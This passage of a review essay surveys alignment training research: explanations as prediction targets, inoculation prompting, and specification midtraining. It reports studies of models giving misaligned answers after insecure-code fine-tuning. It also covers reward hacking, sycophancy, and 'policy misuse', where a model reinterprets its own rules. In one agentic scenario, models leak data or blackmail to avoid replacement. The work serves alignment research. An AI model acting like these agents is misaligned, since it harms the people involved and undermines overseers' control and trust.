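*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on agents that learn from rewards. The agent moves around a small room containing four objects and earns a reward for walking onto the odd one out. In training, three of the objects share a colour, shape and texture, and the target differs from them in all three, so a rule based on any one of these features always finds it. In the conflict test, one object has a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth has nothing unique.

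Some of the agents also had to predict sentences during training. When they were next to an object, they predicted a description of it. After a choice, they predicted the reason it was right or wrong, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". Each agent's sentences mentioned only one feature, either colour, shape or texture. The table shows how often agents chose by each feature in the conflict test, averaged over three training runs.

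| Feature | Agents without explanations | Agents whose sentences named that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest of the three features to learn. When training included explanations, agents chose by whichever feature the explanations had named, even though the test contained no explanations. Training used the same kinds of objects and rewards in every condition, so the explanations must have caused the change in behaviour.

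### Why predicting a sentence changes the choice

The agent's network encodes the picture and passes the result to a memory. Several separate outputs read this memory, including one that selects actions and one that produces sentences. Training minimises

L = L_reward + L_image + 0.033 × L_sentence

where L_reward is the loss for learning from rewards, L_image penalises errors in reconstructing the picture and L_sentence is the negative log-probability of the words in the sentence. To predict "horizontal-striped", the network has to store the object's texture in its memory. The part that selects actions reads the same memory, so texture becomes easier for it to use. Nothing in the loss requires it to do so, which makes the 86.2% figure for texture more impressive.

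The mechanism also depends on the target's colour, shape and texture varying from one training episode to the next. The target was always unique in all three respects, but a striped target might be red in one episode and blue in another, so only the texture could predict the word "striped".

An explanation in Waterbirds-100%, where every waterbird is on water, might not have this property. If every waterbird image came with the sentence "it has webbed feet", the sentence would match the water background as perfectly as the label does, and a network could learn to produce it from the background. Sentences that named the species would be more useful, because a network cannot use the background to tell a mallard from an albatross when both are on water.

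The agents knew no language beforehand and learned the words through many repetitions, so an arbitrary code for each texture might have worked as well as English. Lampinen and colleagues agree that predictions in another form could probably serve the same purpose. The conflict test also did not separate the reasons from the descriptions, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed, and describing textures throughout training may have been enough.

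Most of the controls come from a different version of the task, in which one object is unique in a single feature and the other features come in pairs. Agents with explanations solved 91.3% of these episodes in a two-dimensional room and 92.7% in a three-dimensional one, while agents without them solved 61.9% and 29.5%. Random sentences did not help, so having something extra to predict was not enough. Sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to the agent's actions led to much slower learning. Reconstructing the whole picture provides more information at every step but could not replace the explanations. Practice at finding objects with a named property, such as "red", did not help much either.

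Giving the agents the sentences as input did not help, and it was harmful when the agents also had to predict those sentences. The agents could presumably copy a sentence without working out what it described. Training a model to predict an explanation is therefore quite different from putting the explanation in its prompt.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of task. Lampinen and colleagues cite Hase and Bansal (2021), who found no improvement on language tasks from using explanations as prediction targets.

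### Learning only by watching

The agents in that experiment could try actions and see which earned a reward. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with agents that never acted during training, but learned to predict the recorded actions of a hand-coded expert, along with the sentences. The target was again unique in all three respects, so the expert's actions did not reveal which feature mattered. In the conflict test, the agents again consistently chose by the feature mentioned in their sentences.

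This result is relevant to language models, which learn mostly by predicting recorded text. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a written version of a related game. The player first experiments to find out whether colour, shape or texture earns the reward, then chooses an object by that feature. The prompt contained four example games in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, and the test game rewarded the third. Chinchilla could solve the test game only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. Receiving such text as input had not helped the agents, but Chinchilla had already learned English in training.

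### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting almost reverses this approach by describing the behaviour the designers don't want. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with answers to school mathematics problems, all rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose the designers want the capitals but not the Spanish. Every training answer has both traits, so the answers don't indicate which one to keep.

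The researchers add a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message, to every training example, saying that the model always speaks in Spanish. They fine-tune the model on the unchanged answers, then remove the instruction and test the model on general questions. GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but often used capitals. When the training instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish without capitals. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct displayed exactly one of the two traits under two test system prompts.

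| Fine-tuning | Test prompt | Capitals, in English | Spanish, without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | "You are a helpful assistant." | 1% | 3% |
| No inoculation | The same, plus "Be concise." | 2% | 0% |
| Instruction asks for Spanish | "You are a helpful assistant." | 35% | 4% |
| Instruction asks for Spanish | The same, plus "Be concise." | 75% | 0% |
| Instruction asks for capitals | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0% | 100% |
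| Instruction asks for capitals | The same, plus "Be concise." | 0% | 96% |

The two traits always appeared together in the training data, and without inoculation the model learned both. A one-sentence inoculation separated them almost perfectly when the unwanted trait was capitals, and less reliably when it was Spanish. In GPT-4.1, asking for Spanish also weakened the learning of capitals, and the researchers do not know why.

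### How a prompt can account for a behaviour

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training does less to change the model's default. As an invented example, suppose the original model answers in Spanish with probability 0.001 and in capitals with probability 0.001, independently. An instruction to speak Spanish raises the probability of Spanish to 0.95 and leaves the probability of capitals at 0.001.

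| | Probability before training | Loss, −ln p | Pressure to change, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, no instruction | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
| Spanish, with instruction | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Capitals, with or without instruction | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.999 |

The last column is the size of the gradient when a single number in the model controls a yes-or-no choice. The instruction makes the initial gradient towards Spanish about 20 times smaller and leaves the gradient towards capitals unchanged. The model can therefore remove most of its loss by learning to write in capitals.

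*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the same idea in terms of rewards. Let π₀ be the original model, x a request, y a response, C₀ a neutral prompt and Cₛ a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait. The amount by which the second prompt raises the log-probability of the response is

A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, Cₛ) − log π₀(y | x, C₀)

Fine-tuning can be treated as if it followed the reward r = β log[q(y | x)/π₀(y | x, C₀)], where q is the distribution of responses in the training data and β is a constant. Replacing C₀ with Cₛ leaves a reward of r − βA. For the language of the answers in the invented example, r/β is ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 and A is ln(0.95/0.001) = 6.86, so the remaining reward is only 0.05β.

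If this account is right, a prompt should work only when the model already associates it with the trait. To test this, Tan and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to speak German after "You are Alice." and Spanish after "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned it on German answers. When those answers came with the Alice prompt, the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. When they came with a standard helpful-assistant prompt, it spoke German even as Bob. If the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not keep German from spreading to other prompts, so it must have worked through what the model had learned about Alice. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment that linked Alice to capitals.

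More evidence comes from a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025). They measured how strongly each candidate prompt produced the unwanted behaviour before training and how well it worked as an inoculation. The two measures had correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, no prompt made the original model write code that cheated on its tests, yet some of the same prompts worked well as inoculations. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, also found that inoculation prompts often failed to produce harmful advice, possibly because the original model refused. These cases do not refute the account, because a prompt could make a behaviour much less surprising without making it common enough to appear in a sample of answers. But they mean that testing prompts on the original model can miss some that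 would work.

### Tests on less artificial data

Wichers and colleagues also applied the method to a spurious feature. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test set reversed this correlation. Adding an instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy lost to the biased data. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions that named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much worse.

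Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, a broader side effect of fine-tuning. For example, training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example almost eliminated these answers. The model still wrote insecure code, probably because the prompt described a malicious character rather than the coding flaws. Another effective prompt mentioned errors, but a similarly worded prompt about writing code for users that didn't mention them had no such benefit.

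### Wording and the return of the trait

Small changes in wording can make an inoculation prompt much less effective. For the model trained on insecure code, "You are malicious." brought misaligned answers close to zero, but "You are evil." did much less. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a model on data in which the user was always right and the answers agreed with the user, and the model learned to agree with wrong users too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct." reduced this tendency, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit.

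The meaning of an inoculation prompt sometimes hardly seems to matter. Tan and colleagues instructed one copy of GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on these lists, another copy named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Using prompts about loving owls during training prevented this change, and so did a prompt about hating owls, but a prompt about loving birds did not. The word "owl" apparently mattered more than what the prompt said about owls, so a designer cannot tell whether an inoculation prompt will work just by reading it.

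The unwanted behaviour can also return after training. Tan and colleagues tested the inoculated insecure-code models with other system prompts. "You are evil." brought back misaligned answers, which isn't surprising because it resembles the training prompt, but so did "You write insecure code." and "You write secure code." Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, likewise found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts.

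*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, prompts revived a suppressed behaviour more strongly when the model's internal state was closer to its state under the training prompt, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning. "You write secure code." may therefore bring back misalignment because it resembles a training set full of coding requests, regardless of its wording about security. The evidence is correlational, but it fits the view that inoculation makes a behaviour less common by default without removing it from the model.

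### Inoculating only part of the data

Ordinary inoculation includes no examples of how the model should behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, address this by leaving some examples uninoculated. They assume that 5% of the training examples are clean, showing only the wanted trait, while the rest show both traits. They pair the clean examples with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait, some of which explicitly reject it, and give all the other examples the inoculation prompt.

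The researchers also repeat the clean examples until they make up 25% of the training data. For instance, in a run of 10,000 examples, 500 clean ones would each appear five times.

They tested this on six pairs of traits, such as French with capitals and historical background with dangerous advice about extreme sports. In all six pairs, the unwanted trait appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation when prompts did not ask for it. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average. Ordinary inoculation improved when it used the same clean examples equally often, but it still did worse, so the prompts attached to those examples explain part of the gain.

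Misclassifying mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait much more common, but inoculating clean examples by mistake did little harm. Designers should therefore inoculate any example they are unsure about.

The method still needs a few examples that separate the two traits. Fully confounded data contain none, so someone would have to write them. These clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. In the test with French and capitals, clean answers that showed neither trait left the model using little more French than before fine-tuning. Even with good examples, the unwanted behaviour returned when a prompt contained an explicit request for it.

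### Replacing the prompt with a new word

An English inoculation prompt resembles many other English prompts, which may be why the behaviour returns so easily. A newly invented word would not resemble them, but it would also mean nothing to the model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) give a new token a meaning by training the model, before fine-tuning, on documents in which AI systems behave unsafely only in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token. They then fine-tune a model with 120 billion parameters on risky advice, with the token in the system prompt, and test it without the token. The table shows how often its answers were misaligned.

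| Documents and test prompt | Questions asking for advice | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 49% | 41% |
| Documents, neutral prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The method more than halved misalignment under a neutral prompt and still let wanted traits, such as answering in German, carry over to the tests. But the ordinary word "quarantine", without the special token, undid almost all of the improvement. Plain inoculation prompting did better on the questions asking for advice and about as well on the broader tests. The new method was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one.

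A control experiment suggests that the documents' subject explains only part of the effect. On average, documents about unsafe behaviour reduced misalignment by 31.5 points on questions asking for advice and 20.3 points on the broader tests. Documents that linked the token to harmless behaviour, such as relating every question to baking, still reduced it by 9.3 and 13.3 points, or about 30% and 66% as much. The system prompt without the documents did not help. Learning that the token marks a special context may therefore be enough for some of the benefit, even if the documents never mention the unwanted behaviour.

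Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, train only the vectors for a new token, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. The token then replaces the English inoculation prompt during fine-tuning, which also includes clean examples. Before deployment, they delete the token's vectors so that nothing a user types can produce the token.

When given the English inoculation prompt, a Qwen model trained on advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 32% of the time with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, but only 0.1% of the time with the new method. The new method also worked for a dataset of reward hacks, which are answers that exploit flaws in how they are scored. It failed for sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the wanted trait. The unwanted behaviour also remains in the weights. An automated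 search with access to the weights found prompts that brought back some of this behaviour in two of the three models.

These weaknesses matter in practice because developers already use inoculation. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used English inoculation prompts in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Naming what to learn and what to attribute to the prompt

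An explanation can help even when the data contain a spurious feature that nobody has noticed, because whoever writes it only needs to know the right feature. Writing an inoculation prompt requires knowing the unwanted behaviour. The sentences about texture steered the agents away from both colour and shape without mentioning either, but the instruction about ambiance could help only because the researchers knew about that correlation. Broad prompts reduce this problem somewhat. The prompt about a malicious assistant also reduced misalignment in models trained on answers expressing odd artistic preferences, although none of those answers was overtly malicious.

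Inoculation also has a limit that explanations avoid. Suppose someone trained a classifier on Waterbirds-100% with the instruction "sort these photographs by their backgrounds". A model that could follow this instruction would already give every training label correctly, so its loss would be close to zero and training would teach it almost nothing about birds. Inoculation worked for capitalised Spanish because language and capitalisation are separate properties of an answer, and the prompt accounted for only one of them. In the restaurant reviews, knowing whether a review mentioned ambiance narrowed the score but did not determine it, so the model still had to use the rest of the review.

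An explanation can supply information about the bird even when the labels supply none, provided its words can't be predicted from the background. But the labels would still reward using the background, so the explanation has to make the bird easier to use, as the sentences about texture made texture easier to use than colour. The attention maps that Petryk and colleagues made from a phrase also favour the bird, but they are used to penalize the model directly for relying on the rest of the picture.

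The experiments don't show which method works better, because one group trained small agents from scratch and the others fine-tuned language models. A designer could also use both methods on the same data. For example, a prompt could ask the model to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance, while each training answer includes a sentence about what the reviewer thought of the food.

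## Training on a written specification before the examples

Explanations and inoculation prompts accompany individual training examples, but a developer can also train a model on a whole specification before it sees any examples. Some AI companies write a specification for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They usually teach it by fine-tuning the model on conversations that comply with it, but those conversations also fit many other rules. Model spec midtraining adds an earlier stage that teaches the model the specification's contents.

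### How model spec midtraining works

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, start with a written specification and have a language model write a large, varied set of documents that discuss it. They then train the target model to predict these documents, as it predicted web text in pretraining. The loss has the same form as in instruction tuning but counts every token of a document, including those that give reasons. The documents contain no user requests to answer, so what the model learns from them has to carry over to its replies. In the last stage, alignment fine-tuning, the model learns from conversations that show the intended behaviour.

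The researchers' main example is about cheese preferences. Preferring cream cheese to Brie could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value at all. The researchers wrote one specification that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

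In tests on other subjects, the first copy consistently preferred more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second more often endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. Copies that received the documents but not the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, which suggests that the two stages worked together.

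Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. Documents about affordability can make a model favour cheap things without any help from the cheese conversations. To separate the two effects, they calculated

(T_both − T_cheese) − (T_documents − T_neither)

where T measures how strongly a model shows the value after training on both the documents and the cheese conversations, on only one of them, or on neither. A positive result means that the documents had a larger effect when the cheese conversations followed. Of the 12 combinations of model and value, six were clearly positive, one was marginally positive and five were not distinguishable from zero. For Llama, the result was 0.16 for American values and −0.04 for affordability.

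The replication was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used only one training run per condition. It still suggests that, in some cases, documents reliably shift a model's values without changing what the model learns from the examples.

### Harmful actions by agents

Li and colleagues also tested the method on a safety problem. The model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explains how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations that didn't involve tools or emails.

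Li and colleagues used deliberative alignment as their baseline, which Guan and colleagues introduced at OpenAI in 2024. In its first stage, a model reasons about a specification included in its prompt before answering. The developers then remove the specification and fine-tune the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the rules from memory. The full method continues with reinforcement learning, which Li and colleagues left out.

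The table shows how often the models took harmful actions. Baines and colleagues later measured the released models again, and their figures are in the "repeated" columns.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, original | Qwen2.5-32B, repeated | Qwen3-32B, original | Qwen3-32B, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 67% | 54% | 51% |
| Fine-tuning with reasoning (baseline) | 48% | 48% | 14% | 14% |
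| Midtraining, then fine-tuning with reasoning | 5% | 3% | 7% | 11% |

Midtraining made a very large difference for Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, the baseline already removed most of the harmful actions, and in the repeated measurements midtraining improved on it by only 3 points. In the original study, midtraining followed by fine-tuning without written reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. Developers may prefer to leave reasoning out of the training data so that they can still monitor a model through its reasoning.

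Midtraining also reduced the number of examples needed. After midtraining on about 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 matched ordinary fine-tuning with roughly 40 times as much fine-tuning data. For Qwen3, the factor was 60 without reasoning in the examples and 10 with it. But when Qwen3 received up to 80,000 examples with reasoning, both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents may therefore add little once there are enough good examples, although a harder test might still reveal a difference.

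### Rules, reasons and subrules

A specification can list rules with or without explaining them. Explanations might help a model decide what to do in cases the rules don't mention, but they might also be too vague to constrain it. More detailed rules would cover more cases directly.

Li and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another added the reasons behind them, and the third divided them into many subrules. They made the second and third equally long and used the same amount of training data for all three. Models trained on either of the longer specifications took fewer harmful actions than models trained on the rules alone.

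The researchers also looked for "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. After training on the bare rules, this appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5 and 6% for Qwen3. Subrules reduced these figures to 12% and 2%, and reasons to 2% and 0%. Reasons make this harder because the model has to reconcile its reinterpretation with the rule's purpose as well as its wording. Reasons clearly outperformed subrules only on this one kind of error in one set of scenarios, so the result doesn't establish that reasons are generally better.

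In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they put the reasons in the training answers. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before the added training, it did so 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant refused similar opportunities lowered the rate only to 15%.

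The researchers then generated new refusals with an added instruction about ethics and openness, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still refused in every transcript, but it discussed its values and obligations more often. Training on the best version of this data reduced harmful actions to about 3%. The assistant refused in both datasets, so most of the improvement must have come from how it explained its refusals.

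A smaller dataset, which did not resemble the tests, consisted of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate of harmful actions to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with the test-like transcripts required about 85 million tokens. The smaller dataset also led to better results on a broader automated assessment. Much of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, and the rate was 19% without that step.

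Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a smaller Haiku-class model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

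### A charter tested against profit

In the experiments on Qwen and Claude, the fine-tuning data supported the specification or at least did not contradict it. Baines and colleagues built a fictional setting, Dispatch, where they could control whether the data supported the specification. A model has to assign trading crews to voyages, and it can either follow a charter or choose the crew with the lowest total price.

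Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it is skilled enough, has completed fewer than three voyages that week and has any specialty the voyage requires. Among qualified crews, the one with the fewest voyages that year has priority, and three further rules settle ties. The charter never mentions price. In one training example, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. The totals below are each crew's fees plus wages.

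| Crew | Skill | Total price in coins |
|---|---|---|
| Kest | 5 | 405 |
| Uvara | 2 | 510 |
| Ilyan | 3 | 795 |
| Jorra | 2 | 815 |
| Aldren | 3 | 890 |

Kest is both the only crew with enough skill and the cheapest, so this example fits both rules. If Kest charged 40 coins per sailor per day instead of 20, its total would be 705. Kest would still be the correct choice under the charter, but Uvara would be the cheapest crew, so the altered case would be a conflict test.

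The researchers midtrained versions of GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on documents about clerks who follow the charter, clerks who maximise profit, or unrelated subjects. They then fine-tuned each version on 8,192 assignments. In one condition, every assignment fitted both rules. In the others, they replaced 164 assignments (2%) with cases where the rules disagreed and the answer followed one of them. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew in the conflict test.

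| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Charter, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% | 94% |
| Unrelated, 190 million tokens | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit, 190 million tokens | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When the examples were ambiguous, training on the charter documents first raised charter-following by 53 points compared with training on unrelated documents. With 164 examples that favoured profit, the advantage shrank to 8 points, and using a billion tokens of documents barely helped. Charter-following in two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, fell from 65% to 9% and from 75% to 5%, respectively. The documents had no noticeable effect on a 4-billion-parameter model, even without conflicting examples.

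After midtraining on profit and fine-tuning with 164 examples that favoured the charter, GLM-4.5-Air still chose the profitable crew 46% of the time and the charter's crew 38%. Baines and colleagues write that conflicting examples reversed the preference in both directions, which is too strong for this model. Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences between them could be due to chance.

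The conflicting examples made the charter-midtrained model's assignments much more sensitive to price, but ordinary conversation did not reveal the change. The model recalled the charter's clauses about equally well with and without those examples, and it was about as likely to state a preference for following rules over maximising profit. In tests on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prompt with an instruction to follow the charter by name did not help noticeably, but a prompt containing the charter's rules did.

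### Rules without demonstrations

In another experiment, every fine-tuning answer followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules ever decided the result. The other two were the limit of three voyages a week and a tie-breaker that favours crews with more recorded deferrals. The documents covered all seven rules. Even without the documents, models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly from the examples.

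The documents helped less with the other two rules. In cases that depended on those rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% after training on unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models improved, but someone who had read and accepted the charter would have applied the two rules whenever they mattered.

About half of the charter documents contained worked cases in which a clerk applied a rule to particular crews. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with the same amount of general description. In a separate experiment on Gemma 3 12B with ambiguous fine-tuning, they removed the worked cases for every rule, and charter-following fell from 65% to 37%. It was 22% after training on unrelated documents, so about two-thirds of the original gain depended on the worked examples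 in the charter documents.

Fine-tuning a model on examples of some rules in a specification can weaken its use of the rest. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and described its rules in midtraining documents. Fine-tuning then demonstrated four of the rules and omitted four. Before fine-tuning, GLM-4.5-Air applied the omitted rules in 74.6% of test problems designed to require them. This fell to 67.8% after training with 256 examples and to 49.6% with 1,024. Over the same training, its use of the demonstrated rules rose from 75.8% to 91.2%. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, use of the omitted rules fell from 47.7% to 9.2%. The models may have learned that code in this language looks like the examples, which didn't use the omitted rules.

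The researchers also used reinforcement learning, rewarding a Gemma 4 model for correct assignments in cases where the charter and profit agreed. Without visible reasoning, the charter documents then increased charter-following in the conflict test by only 8 points, compared with 34 points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples according to the paper's text, or 20 according to its full results. When the model could reason before answering, reinforcement learning slightly reduced the documents' existing advantage. The model often mentioned the charter in its reasoning, sometimes in phrases that had appeared only in the midtraining documents, but still chose the cheapest crew.

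### Why a few counterexamples can outweigh many documents

The Bayesian formula for combining text and examples suggests a possible explanation for the charter result, though Baines and colleagues did not test it. Suppose a learner considers only two rules, the charter and the lowest price, and expects 1% of answers to break whichever rule is correct. The 8,028 ambiguous examples fit both rules, so they leave the odds unchanged. Each of the other 164 examples has a probability of 99% under the price rule and at most 1% under the charter, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the price rule by at least 99.

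Even if the documents had made the charter a million times as likely as the price rule, three such examples would bring the odds to about even. A fourth would make the price rule about 96 times as likely as the charter. The conflicting examples made up just 2% of the fine-tuning data, but they were the only ones that could distinguish the rules, and all of them favoured price. Random errors could not easily explain them, since such errors would also have appeared among the ambiguous examples.

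Adding documents would not solve this problem, because they all express the same short set of rules and so are not independent evidence. Another memo about the charter would add little evidence about whether this particular model should follow it. The formula also allows for a description that doesn't apply to the learner's task, a case that Nguyen and colleagues studied. Documents about clerks in general might not apply to the model's own replies, and the examples provide evidence about whether they do. The model could then disregard the charter in its assignments while still knowing what it requires. This would explain why its knowledge didn't change, but not why it continued to state a preference for following rules.

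Two results from Kutasov and colleagues also suggest that a model may not fully apply a description to itself. Claude Sonnet 4 took more harmful actions when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on documents about the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

The two-rule calculation wrongly predicts an almost complete switch to the charter in the profit-midtrained model. It also fails when 10% of the examples favour the charter, 10% favour profit and the rest are ambiguous. The two kinds of conflicting example should cancel out, so that the documents determine which rule the model follows, but this mixture removed most of the documents' effect. For a learner that also considered a mixed rule, such as choosing each crew about half the time, the conflicting examples would be good evidence against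 both pure rules.

A replication of the email-agent experiment is harder to explain this way. Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the specification. Harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6% to 31% with midtraining and from 44% to 65% without it. Midtraining kept the rate lower but did not make the increase smaller. An ideal learner choosing between complying and violating would have followed the 98% of answers that complied. The few bad answers may have had broad effects, as training on insecure code does in emergent misalignment.

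### Results from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI found little benefit from a different kind of midtraining. The company trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on some 340 million tokens from a dataset by Tice and colleagues. The documents were stories, articles and lectures about AIs that faced a choice and acted well, and they often gave the reasons. A second copy trained on documents about AIs that acted badly, and a third trained on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and related questions, without safety training.

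The three copies ranked in the expected order on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On most of the chat tests, the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. The two exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where the documents about good behaviour helped more, and a benchmark of concern for human well-being, where the documents about bad behaviour helped more. On tests of agents, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures of any kind may make a model more responsive to later training.

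This negative result covers only stories. OpenAI lists teaching a model its own specification as something to try next. The researchers add that 340 million tokens might be too few and that the documents might work better if introduced earlier, during pretraining.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported more positive results with Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a list of desirable traits, midtrained the model on documents in which Gemini had those traits, and fine-tuned it on conversations that showed the same traits. They then ran four tests in unfamiliar situations, including agent tasks and long conversations with a person suffering from delusions. Fine-tuning improved alignment in all four. Midtraining improved it in most and often added to the benefit of fine-tuning.

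Early midtrained versions could name more of the traits when asked about important values, but they did not yet reliably show them in conversation. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and midtraining often damaged the model's other abilities. The traits document that eventually worked best also explained how to balance the traits and when not to follow them. The researchers think this helped, but they did not test its effect separately.

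Their conversations also taught Gemini an unintended rule. The team wrote examples to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but together they also fitted the rule "always ask for clarification", and the model did so even when asked "What is 1+1?". Mixing in ordinary conversations made such problems less likely.

In December, Anthropic's Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also seen this. Training on transcripts that resembled the tests reduced harmful actions in the tests without a corresponding improvement in broader audits, while training on advice conversations did better in both. Lindsey's remark fits these results, but it suggests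 that better training data had not solved the general problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Which differences could reconcile the results

The amount of text probably doesn't explain why some experiments succeeded and others did not. OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues and found a much smaller effect. In the charter experiment, increasing the text from 190 million to a billion tokens changed almost nothing. Model size matters at the lower end, since the documents had no effect on the smallest Gemma model, but experiments on larger models produced both positive and negative results.

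The documents' content is a more plausible reason. Li and colleagues connected particular behaviours to the values behind them, and Google DeepMind's documents were about Gemini itself. OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs, so the model had less reason to treat them as describing its own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues did reduce harmful actions with 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, so stories alone are not the problem. Worked cases may also matter, since much of the charter's effect depended on them.

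Later training probably explains more of the difference in results. Midtraining worked best where the fine-tuning examples or rewards supported the same behaviour, as in the experiments on Qwen, Gemini and Claude. It also worked when supervised examples were consistent with either of two rules. It had much less effect when even a few examples favoured the other rule, and little lasting effect when long reasoning training included no further guidance on safety. The tests also differed, and results varied between them even within OpenAI's experiment, where documents about good behaviour helped in a blackmail scenario but made no significant difference on average in the agent tests.

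These comparisons involve different companies, models and tests, so they cannot isolate a cause. A more direct experiment would be to midtrain some copies of one model on Anthropic's constitution documents and others on OpenAI's stories, then give some copies from each group harmlessness training and the rest reasoning training. If the constitution documents lost their effect only after reasoning training, the later training would be the main reason for the disagreement. If they kept their effect and the stories did not, the main reason would be the content of the documents.

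## What a description leaves out

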